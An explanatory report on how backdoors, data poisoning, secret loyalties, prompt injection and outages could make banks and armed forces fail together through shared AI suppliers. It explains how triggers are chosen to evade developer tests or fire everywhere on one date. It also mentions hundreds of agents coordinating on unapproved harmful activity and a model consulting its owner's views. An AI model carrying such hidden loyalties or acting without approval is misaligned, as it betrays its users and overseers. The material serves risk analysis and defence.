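# Backdoors and shared failure when one AI system serves both finance and defence

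## What does it mean to say that an AI system is compromised?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is compromised, in the strict sense, when someone has changed it, or something it depends on, secretly or without permission and in a way that affects what it does. Banks, exchanges, armed forces and weapons manufacturers increasingly use AI models they did not build. A few companies train the most capable models, and everyone else rents access or installs a copy. The customer inherits whatever is in the model, including anything its developer does not know about.

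A bank and a defence contractor that have never dealt with each other can both receive flawed code if their programmers use the same version of a compromised coding model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine such a case, set in late 2028. Chinese intelligence officers break into an American AI company, work out how it filters its training data, and flood public code repositories with material that will pass the filter. The company's next model writes good code almost everywhere, but when it detects signs of an American code base, such as naming styles that only federal contractors use, it occasionally adds a subtle bug, such as a gap in a login check. It does this rarely enough that the error rate looks normal. Neither the bank nor the contractor introduced the flaw, and checking that they had the supplier's genuine release would not have helped, because that release was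 flawed. In the scenario, the company takes nine months to discover the problem, and by then nobody can separate the safe code from the rest.

### Models, weights and agents

A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, images or other data as numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces an output, such as a label for a picture or a probability for each possible next word. The function contains numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model. They repeatedly run examples through it, measure how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjust the weights slightly to shrink the gap.

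If a trained model has a rule for flagging suspicious payments, it is spread across billions of weights rather than written down. An engineer cannot check those weights for a malicious instruction by reading them, as they could with a program. Anyone who can change the weights can change the model's behaviour, and an attacker may be able to do this by altering the training data.

An agent is a model that can act through tools. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), software around the model carries out what the model's output calls for, such as running code, and feeds the result back in as new input until the task is done. An agent's bad command may therefore take effect before anyone has looked at it, whereas a human reader can still reject a chatbot's bad answer.

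### Who can change what

An AI supply chain is everything a deployed model depends on. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation firm Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), divides it into five layers: hardware; computing infrastructure; a core of data, algorithms and models; deployment; and connections to users and other software. Different people can access each layer.

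Training data is the most open to tampering. Developers collect most of it from the public internet, so anyone who can publish a web page or a code repository can try to add malicious data. The attempt may well fail because the attacker cannot control what survives filtering; Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". Later in training, developers use smaller and mostly private datasets, which their own staff and outside annotation contractors can alter. If the developer also trains on users' thumbs-up ratings, outsiders can tamper with this stage too by manipulating those ratings.

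The developer's engineers have access to the finished weights, as does any intruder who gets into the storage where they are kept. An intruder can train a doctored model elsewhere and swap it in without poisoning the developer's training data. Even more people can alter models that developers release for anyone to download, since third parties adapt them and upload the results. The public platform Hugging Face hosted over 2.5 million models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

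The weights run inside ordinary software, much of it open-source libraries. The maintainers of these libraries can push an update that thousands of systems install automatically. The cloud operator's administrators and the makers of chips and firmware control the layer below this software. The institution partly controls the last layer, connected tools, because it decides what the model may read and do. But plug-in authors can change their plug-ins, and outsiders write much of what the model reads in emails, invoices and web pages.

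Institutions often cannot see most of their AI supply chain. In work by Plexal and GCSCC, 78% of workshop participants reported that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of it. Only 18 people from 13 organisations completed the survey, though they included people from finance and defence.

### Three ways of running a model

What a supplier can still see and do after the sale depends mostly on where the model runs.

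In the simplest arrangement, the bank uses the supplier's own service, sending each request over the internet to the supplier's machines and getting an answer back. The supplier holds the weights, so it can update the model, adjust the safeguards around it or switch it off, and the bank can see little of this. The bank's data also passes through the supplier's machines. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required customer data for that model to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards.

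In a rented cloud enclave, a walled-off part of a cloud company's data centres, the cloud company operates between the model's supplier and the customer. A well-documented example is Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The supplier delivers its model, and AWS copies it into accounts that AWS owns and the supplier cannot enter. AWS's *Data protection* explains that the supplier therefore sees no customer prompts, outputs or logs. The supplier still sets terms. AWS's *Data retention* lists three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, that customers can normally use only if they let AWS keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and have people review them. Anthropic requires the review, and AWS carries it out without passing the content on. The customer therefore places in AWS much of the trust it would otherwise have to place in the supplier.

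The third option is to run the model on the institution's own machines. The institution then holds the weights. It can keep them off the internet, refuse updates, log everything and open the model up for inspection, while the supplier sees nothing and can change nothing unless the customer installs a new version. Military users want something close to this separation for secret work, whoever owns the hardware. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic*, reported on a court filing in which the company argues that it has no visibility and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed its technology. (The filing is one side's account in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.)

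None of these arrangements removes a backdoor that training has already put in the weights. The backdoor works the same way on the supplier's servers, in an AWS account or on a machine with no network connection. A drawback of isolating the machine is that the supplier cannot notice odd behaviour or send a fix.

### Backdoors, poisoning and secret loyalties

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately placed in a model and that stays dormant until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, appears. The trigger might be a phrase, a date, a company's name or a marking on a vehicle. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. Banerjee and Aarne point out that attackers who worry about setting off a backdoor too early can require several triggers at once. For example, the developer's own tests are unlikely to include an American code base together with the name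 of one particular contractor.

The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which examined what could go wrong when people outsource training or download a ready-made model. In its outsourcing scenario, a buyer specifies the structure of the network, receives a set of weights, and accepts them if accuracy on held-out test data reaches a threshold. A malicious trainer wants weights that pass this test but produce a different output from an honest model's for every input $x$ with a secret property, written $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$. The trainer does this by adding doctored examples to the training set. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier of American road signs to read a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. The classifier lost less than 1% accuracy on clean images. They then retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs.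 Its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was in the picture, so a backdoor can survive when a buyer adapts a tampered model to a new task.

Data poisoning is a method of attack, and a backdoor is one possible result. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's NCSC signed by cyber agencies from eight countries, defines data poisoning as malicious modification of data that can affect the final model or its outputs. Poisoned data may instead make the model worse or biased. Someone can also introduce a backdoor without poisoning any data in the developer's own training set, by altering or replacing the weights directly. Many experiments have tested how well these routes work in practice.

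A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person or group, whom researchers call the principal. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes these dispositions on two scales. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from a single password to every conversation in which the principal has something at stake. The second is how much freedom the model has in acting on it, from one fixed output to whatever would serve the principal best. The classic backdoor is at the narrow end of both scales.

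Other cases fall in between. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage a user towards extreme action when the conversation showed that the user held extreme views and that acting on them would benefit a certain politician. The trigger is a kind of situation rather than a particular word, and the payload is a kind of advice. Banerjee and Aarne reserve their term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for a principal across many situations without a specific trigger. Narrow loyalties exist in the laboratory, but *A research agenda for secret loyalties* left open whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods.

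### Five conditions that people run together

Security engineers sort threats by whether they damage confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted) or availability (the system works when someone needs it). A bank or a ministry may call its AI system "compromised" in any of five conditions, which differ in which of these properties they damage.

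| Condition | What it threatens | Can it strike many users at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Integrity first; the payload may also leak data or stop work | Yes: every copy of the weights carries it |
| Ordinary software vulnerability | Any of the three, depending on the flaw | Yes, wherever the same unpatched code runs |
| Manipulation through input | Any of the three | Often one target at a time; many if their systems read the same planted text |
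| Outage or withdrawal | Availability | Yes, and immediately |
| Misbehaviour without tampering | Reliability of the output, and sometimes confidentiality or availability | Yes: every copy of the version shares it |

An ordinary vulnerability is in the code around the model. It is usually a mistake, and an engineer who finds the faulty line can fix it. New Zealand's NCSC notes critical flaws in several major AI frameworks and libraries. Some of these flaws would let an attacker steal access tokens or run their own code. Attackers who deliberately tamper with shared code can compromise many projects at once. In the "Shai-Hulud" attack of 2025, they took over a handful of popular software packages and compromised up to 25,000 projects, according to a RUSI commentary. A model file can also carry conventional malware that runs when someone loads it, even though the model itself performs as expected.

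Both conditions occur in the story of the bank and the contractor, where the backdoor makes the model write an ordinary vulnerability into the bank's own software. Even if the bank's engineers patched every bug they found, they could still be using the model that wrote them.

Manipulation through input does not change a model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through one channel, so text in a document can pass for a command. In an attack of this kind, called prompt injection, an invoice might contain a line telling a bank's agent to change the payee's account number. Prompt injection is easy to confuse with a backdoor because a backdoor's trigger also arrives through the input. With prompt injection, however, the attacker has to find words that work on a model without a backdoor, whereas someone who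 planted a backdoor chose the trigger beforehand, and it can be as innocuous as a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues made the same distinction for images. They regarded inputs that fool a network without a backdoor as exploiting bugs, and expected backdoors to remain a threat even if those bugs were fixed.

An outage or withdrawal can disrupt an institution's work without the model producing any bad output. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers in order to comply. Nobody had tampered with the weights, but for an institution whose work depended on one of those models, the effect was as abrupt as an attack.

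A model can also misbehave when nobody has tampered with it. Its integrity is then intact on Banerjee and Aarne's definition, which requires only that the model be free from secret or unauthorised modification. Because the definition covers secret changes, an executive who is authorised to change the model but secretly makes it loyal to himself has still compromised it. The distinction between a compromised model and a faulty one will matter to investigators, but hardly to users while the outputs are wrong. In July 2025 people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its origin.

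If that explanation is right, whether Grok 4 had a secret loyalty depends on which definition is used. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* counts a loyalty only if somebody caused it intentionally, which rules out an accident. The definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* requires only that the model's outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests and that operators, auditors and users have not been told. Grok 4 arguably fits that definition. A customer who saw only its answers could not easily have told whether the behaviour was accidental or planned.

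## How far do banks and armed forces rely on the same AI systems?

Banks and armed forces buy AI from many of the same companies, but public records rarely show that they run the same model. This matters because a backdoor is carried in a model's weights, and two customers of one company may use different weights. The best figures on finance cover Britain, while the best records on defence cover the United States, and neither measures the overlap between the two sectors.

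### What the finance surveys measure

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, gives the main figures on concentration in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). They come from surveys of UK firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran in 2022 and 2024. When firms named their outside suppliers of AI models, the top three companies made up 18% of the names in 2022 and 44% in 2024. The top three's share in 2024 was 73% for cloud services and 33% for data, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024).

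The 44% is a share of the suppliers that firms named, not of the sector's AI work. A bank that runs its fraud checks on a supplier's model may therefore count for no more than a broker that has tried the same supplier's chatbot. The survey also covered machine learning of every kind, so the suppliers may include specialists in fraud scoring as well as developers of large language models. The Board does not identify the top three. The share has risen steeply since 2022, but the Board says only that concentration "appears to be growing".

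The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of firms were already using AI, and that 17% of their uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models that one developer trains and many customers adapt. Outside suppliers implemented a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. Firms rated only about 16% of the supplier-built uses, and 12% of the foundation-model uses, as highly material, according to the Financial Stability Board. Multiplying these shares gives a rough measure of exposure. About 5% of all reported uses were both supplier-built and highly material, and about 2% were highly material uses of foundation models. The materiality ratings are the firms' own, and the shares count uses rather than money or customers.

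UK firms saw the most benefit in data analysis, in catching fraud and money laundering, and in cybersecurity, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Some of these systems only advise staff, while others act on their own. Lewis Silkin puts the share of uses with automated decision-making at 55%, a category that could include both a system that blocks a card payment by itself and one that passes doubtful cases to an employee. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board judged that institutions were cautiously adopting generative AI, which writes text and code, and that its use in critical operations appeared limited. This suggests that few generative systems could move money on their own, though institutions could still use them widely for advisory work, such as summarising documents.

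None of these figures covers the largest banks separately. The Board warns that averages over many small firms can hide how heavily the big ones use AI, and that firms whose strategy depends on AI may prefer not to disclose how they use it. The largest US banks have filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, so they evidently develop some of their own technology, but the applications do not show which systems a bank uses or whose models those systems are built on. The evidence is clearer for smaller institutions. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, found that many of them rely entirely on outside suppliers for AI. In its 2024 survey, over 90% of the respondents that used AI were using chatbots from AI companies.

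The Bank of England and the FCA scheduled another survey for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), and its results may change this picture. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) already describes AI as "rapidly becoming a central, structural component" of global finance. If this is right, the Board's finding of limited critical use may not hold for long.

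### From one model to several in the US military

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

That model was Anthropic's Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California traced the government's use of Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. According to Albon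 (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, the Pentagon also hired Google, OpenAI and xAI that month. But Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, report that Anthropic's models were the first on classified military networks.

Some of that use was inside Maven, a system from the company Palantir that the military uses to analyse data and plan strikes. By September 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A fault in Palantir's software could therefore disrupt all the work it took over from them, whichever language model Maven was using.

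In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to permit two military uses, the administration ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Within hours, according to Scientific American, OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work, including all the work in Maven, had moved to other suppliers by September. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He said the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. Michael and Sankar both have reasons to present the move as painless, but their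 accounts of who supplies the models now are consistent.

The suppliers differ from one network to another. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the suppliers on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's general AI platform. The department, which the administration now calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies for two classified tiers. The lower tier handles information up to the secret level, according to *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network, 2026).

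| System | What it handles | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Sensitive but unclassified information | Google's Gemini first; OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok since August 2026 |
| Maven | Data analysis and strike planning, including classified work | ChatGPT and Grok among others; previously Claude |
| Classified networks in general | Secret information and above | Agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle |

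An agreement is weaker evidence than actual use. Several of the eight companies are better known for cloud services or chips than for models, and the announcement does not specify what each will provide.

It is also hard to tell how much of this AI can do more than answer questions. The War Department counted over 1.3 million GenAI.mil users in five months and said they had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Yet one official complained to Vincent in September that they could not build agents on the platform or connect it to an inbox. The department may be counting customised chatbots as agents, or access may vary between offices.

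Sankar denied that Maven's AI picks the targets. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. That is about 14 seconds of human time per strike, down from roughly four hours (assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks). Even if the system is formally only advisory, a planner working at that pace would have little time to notice a bad recommendation.

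### What a bank and an army could have in common

Banks and armed forces would be most closely linked if they used models with identical weights, and open-weight models are the clearest candidates. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes how Palantir uses Nemotron models for US government agencies, and a bank could download the same files. The supplier surveys do not show whether any large bank relies on them. With closed models, a government agency may use the same product as commercial customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used Anthropic's general commercial model rather than Claude Gov, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

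The military's closed models are often special versions of products that businesses also buy. Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude partly in the software around it. On the commercial version, safeguards can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, but it cannot affect the model's behaviour. Vincent reported that the Pentagon's announcement of ChatGPT Mil focused on features such as chat, files and customised assistants. Those features could equally describe a separately trained model or the public model in a more secure setting.

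If the versions have different weights, what they share depends on when their training diverged. Developers commonly train one base model and then adapt it for different customers. Tampering with the base model could put a backdoor in every version, and later training might not remove it, just as retraining did not remove the backdoor in Gu and colleagues' road-sign classifier. If someone tampered only with the data used to adapt the government version, banks would not receive the backdoor. Customers would need to know the training history of both versions to tell these cases apart.

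The CDC's experience shows that a shared product name is weak evidence of a shared system. Commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and the judge attributed the refusals to the agency's use of that version rather than one tailored for government. Someone who knew only that the CDC and the Pentagon both "used Claude" might have expected the Pentagon to get the same refusals.

A shared cloud company is a different kind of link, and it matters most for outages and attacks on infrastructure. The Financial Stability Board lists AWS, Alibaba, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among key cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Alibaba, have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. Those networks are separate environments, so a failure in the data centre that serves a bank would not necessarily reach them. A flawed update could affect both the bank and the Pentagon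 if the cloud company installed the same software in each environment. Switching models may not remove the dependence on a shared cloud company, since large technology companies increasingly sell models and cloud services together.

Two institutions that share only a supplier still depend on the same staff, security practices and finances, and are exposed to the same legal disputes. In early 2026 the US government barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later held the measure unlawful and found that the government's actions had threatened to cripple the company. A ban like that could endanger the service a bank receives even if the bank's model stayed the same.

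### What the figures leave out

Indirect use may be the largest gap. A bank might buy compliance software whose vendor sends each document to a language model. The bank would have no contract with the model's developer, so its list of AI suppliers might omit the developer. The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities track how much of the software firms buy relies on AI in this way.

Armed forces can also depend on an AI model indirectly. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that its products were integrated with Anthropic, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). A military user of those products could therefore depend on Claude without dealing with Anthropic. Other contractors supply the government with products made with Anthropic's technology, according to the court. Anthropic's role in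 these is harder to trace, because the finished product may not contain a model. If Claude had written flawed code for one of them, removing Claude from the government's networks would not remove the flaw.

Open-weight models leave even fewer records. A bank that downloads one may have no contract to register and no supplier to notify it of a defect. The Board notes that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract but still expose the user to risks from outside. Open models are also prominent. In July 2025, six of the 25 highest-ranked language models on LMArena, a public leaderboard, had open-source licences.

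In the survey, some firms that modify an outside model in-house report it as "third-party", while others report it as "internally developed". Two banks could therefore run nearly the same model while only one appears to depend on a supplier, so official figures may well understate dependence on outside suppliers.

In the Board's survey of its members, fewer than half of the authorities collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. The Board also found little evidence that they examine substitutability (how quickly and fully a firm could replace an AI service) in any depth. Without this analysis, a regulator can see that many banks use one supplier but not which banks could manage without it.

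Some use takes place outside official systems. One US defence official told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and got as much work done at home in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. Market data suggest similar use in finance. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. The result does not identify who was using ChatGPT, and many of them may have been private investors, whom a survey of regulated firms would miss.

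## How could one fault strike many institutions at once?

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw. Sharing an AI system makes institutions more likely to fail at the same time, even if it makes no single bank or army less safe. An economy can cope with one bank failing far more easily than with twenty failing on the same day.

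Suppose each of twenty banks has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years, whether each bank has its own system or all twenty use the same one. But the chance that all twenty fail in the same year is 1 in 100 if they depend on one system, compared with $0.01^{20}$, or 1 in $10^{40}$, if their systems are separate and fail independently.

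With separate systems, at least one of the twenty banks fails in about 18% of years, compared with 1% of years for the shared system. But in nine out of ten years when separate systems fail, only one bank is affected, and the others can take over some of its business. Five or more banks would fail in the same year about once in 730,000 years.

A supervisor who examined each bank separately would find the same 1% risk in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the supervisor would need to know what the banks have in common. Few of the authorities that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) surveyed in 2025 collected data on whether AI was making firms act alike in markets. The FSB had warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a shock to firms with the same models and data could affect them "as if it were a single institution".

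### Four paths from one fault to many failures

In an outage, the model stops working for all its customers at once. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 cut off all their customers within a day. The harm depends on what each customer was using the model for and how long that customer can manage without it.

A backdoor can also activate everywhere at once. An attacker could choose a date as the trigger, which would work even on machines with no network connection. Or the attacker could publish a particular phrase in a news story that many banks' systems will read on the same morning. Each institution would at first see only its own fault, and it might take days for anyone to connect the faults.

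Many institutions can make the same wrong judgment without any attack. Lenders that rate borrowers with the same model will underestimate the same risks. The FSB says firms' models may converge because firms copy one another, few models are good enough, and suppliers often keep their training data secret, so two firms may depend on the same sources without knowing it. In trading, similar models could amplify price swings and make flash crashes (sudden collapses in prices) more likely. The FSB expected little effect on markets if firms used language models mainly to draft documents and look things up.

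Agents can also misbehave together without a backdoor. In the 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused, according to Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

Stolen access spreads in stages. An intruder breaks into a supplier or a connected tool, uses its passwords or updates to reach the supplier's customers, and may then reach those customers' partners. Defenders therefore have more time than in an outage, if they notice the intruder. They may have less time in future. In a letter to G20 finance ministers, the FSB (2026) warned that the most capable AI models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

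The table gives inferred examples of what each path could do. They assume that institutions rely on AI for the work described, but few banks appeared to do so for critical operations in 2025.

| Path | Payments, lending and markets | Logistics, intelligence and command |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous outage | Fraud checks stop, so banks must delay payments or let them through unchecked; loan applications pile up; traders lose their analysis and pull back | Supply requests pile up; analysts fall behind on incoming reports; planners return to slower manual methods |
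| Simultaneous triggering | On a chosen day, agents send payments to the wrong accounts, approve bad loans or sell the same shares | Supplies go to the wrong place; summaries leave out one country's troop movements; planning tools mislead commanders just as an attack begins |
| Same wrong judgment | Fraud filters all miss the same scam; lenders misprice the same risk; traders crowd into the same position | Depots all order too few of the same part; agencies reach the same false conclusion and treat their agreement as confirmation; commanders choose from similar bad options |
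| Stolen access | Intruders make payments in a bank's name, copy loan files and trade on what they learn | Intruders see where supplies are going, read intelligence reports, and watch or alter orders |

The response to a fault can also hit many institutions at once. The FSB warns that if firms all used the "kill switches" on their automated systems in extreme market conditions, they could deepen the crisis. A credible report of a backdoor in a popular model might lead many banks to switch it off on the same day, even if the report later turned out to be false.

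### A faulty update and a malicious one

Two incidents with ordinary software show how far one supplier's problem can spread. The first was an accident involving Falcon, a program made by the American security company CrowdStrike that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection settings to Falcon on its customers' Windows machines, crashing many of them. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) told a US House subcommittee on the company's behalf that the settings included an extra input for which Falcon had no rule, and that checks CrowdStrike had used for a decade missed the mismatch.

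A supplier's share of all machines seems to be a poor guide to the damage it can do. The CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). But CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and many of them ran critical services. The outage grounded planes and cost Fortune 500 companies about $5.4 billion, according to an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix, reported in Fortune (2024). Estimates of the insured losses ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion.

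Financial firms came through the outage fairly well. The UK regulator's review, *CrowdStrike outage*, found that the impact varied from firm to firm, that no part of the sector was hit harder than another, and that consumers suffered little harm. Some of the affected firms provided services to other regulated firms, which spread the disruption. The cash machine network Link recorded a spike in withdrawals on the morning of the outage, according to National Technology News' *Financial firms warned to prepare for tech outages after CrowdStrike chaos*. Many systems were working again within hours, and CrowdStrike had about 99% of its Windows software back online within ten days. If the crashes had lasted for weeks, or if Falcon had been altering payments rather than crashing, the review would probably have been less reassuring.

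Problems at suppliers are common. Francis and Dixon write in *Strengthening resilience across an increasingly interconnected financial system* that UK firms blamed a third party for 27% of the incidents they reported to the FCA in 2025. Only 37% of those were cyber-related, so most were presumably ordinary faults.

The second incident was an attack. SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that US government agencies widely used to monitor and manage computer networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds, beginning as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2020 customers received Orion updates that contained the intruders' code.

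Of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers, 18,000 downloaded a tainted version of its software. The company later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of them, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, SecurityWeek reported. On either count, the intruders hacked well under 1% of the networks open to them. They chose customers of high intelligence value, and their main purpose was espionage, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

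Spies have good reason to be selective, because each additional victim is another chance to be noticed. An attacker who wanted disruption could have tried to use the same access against thousands of networks at once. The more institutions install a compromised product, the more damage an attacker could do, but the number of actual victims depends on what the attacker wants. The same would be true of a backdoored model. A spy might give it a trigger that only a few contractors would ever set off, whereas a government preparing for war might prefer one that activates the backdoor everywhere on the same day.

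GAO's review also covered a separate attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, in which intruders could keep operating after victims had patched the original flaws. An institution that replaces a compromised model may likewise still have to find and remove anyone who used it to get in. GAO found that agencies responding to the two attacks were often slow to share information with each other, and that some had kept too little data for investigators to use.

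### What a second supplier adds

An obvious remedy is to have two suppliers, so that one can take over when the other fails. How much this helps depends on how often the same cause would stop both. Let $p$ be the chance that a given supplier fails in a year, and $b$ the fraction of that chance that comes from causes it shares with the other. A shared cause stops both suppliers with probability $bp$. They can also fail separately in the same year, each with probability $(1-b)p$. Adding the two possibilities gives

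$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx bp + ((1-b)p)^2.$$

Suppose $p$ is 2%. If the suppliers share nothing, so that $b = 0$, the probability that both fail is 0.04%, one-fiftieth of the risk with one supplier. If $b = 0.3$, the probability is about 0.62%, roughly a third of the risk with one supplier. Shared causes account for 0.60 of those 0.62 percentage points. Adding a third supplier exposed to the same causes would therefore lower the risk only to 0.60%, whereas reducing $b$ to 0.1 would lower it to 0.23%.

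Using two suppliers creates a trade-off for the sector as a whole. If the twenty banks split evenly between two suppliers instead of sharing one, and have no fallback, the chance that all twenty fail together drops from 2% to 0.62%. But the chance that at least ten fail rises from 2% to about 3.4%, because either supplier could fail. The expected number of banks that fail stays the same.

Estimating $b$ is the hard part. Two AI companies may rent computers from the same cloud company, use the same software library or collect the same poisoned web pages. Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of how often different models make the same mistakes.

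### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so guessing among them would have produced a match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for guessing.

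Models from the same company more often made the same errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. A bank that bought both might wrongly assume that their errors were independent.

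Models can agree in this way without depending on each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unconnected models may both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so a measurement of excess agreement depends on how often one assumes independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong. Even then, both models may choose the same wrong option because it is more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou corrected for this by checking how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincided.

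They then tested whether choosing dissimilar models helps. From 38 models by 20 providers, they formed groups of five whose members wrote most differently from one another, and had each group answer questions by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by equally capable groups. The researchers think the gain was small partly because the models differed little to begin with.

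The results for code apply more directly to the bank and the contractor whose programmers use the same coding model. The FSB warned in 2024 that financial firms would become more vulnerable if they all relied on the same few code-writing tools. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems and checked which tests each program failed. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model. Instructing the models to be creative made hardly any difference. The programs' failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, so a second model may help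 less in unusual conditions.

If two suppliers also gave only 44% of the possible gain, $b$ in the formula would be about 0.57, and both would fail in about 1.1% of years. This is a very rough estimate, since the experiment measured bugs rather than outages or break-ins.

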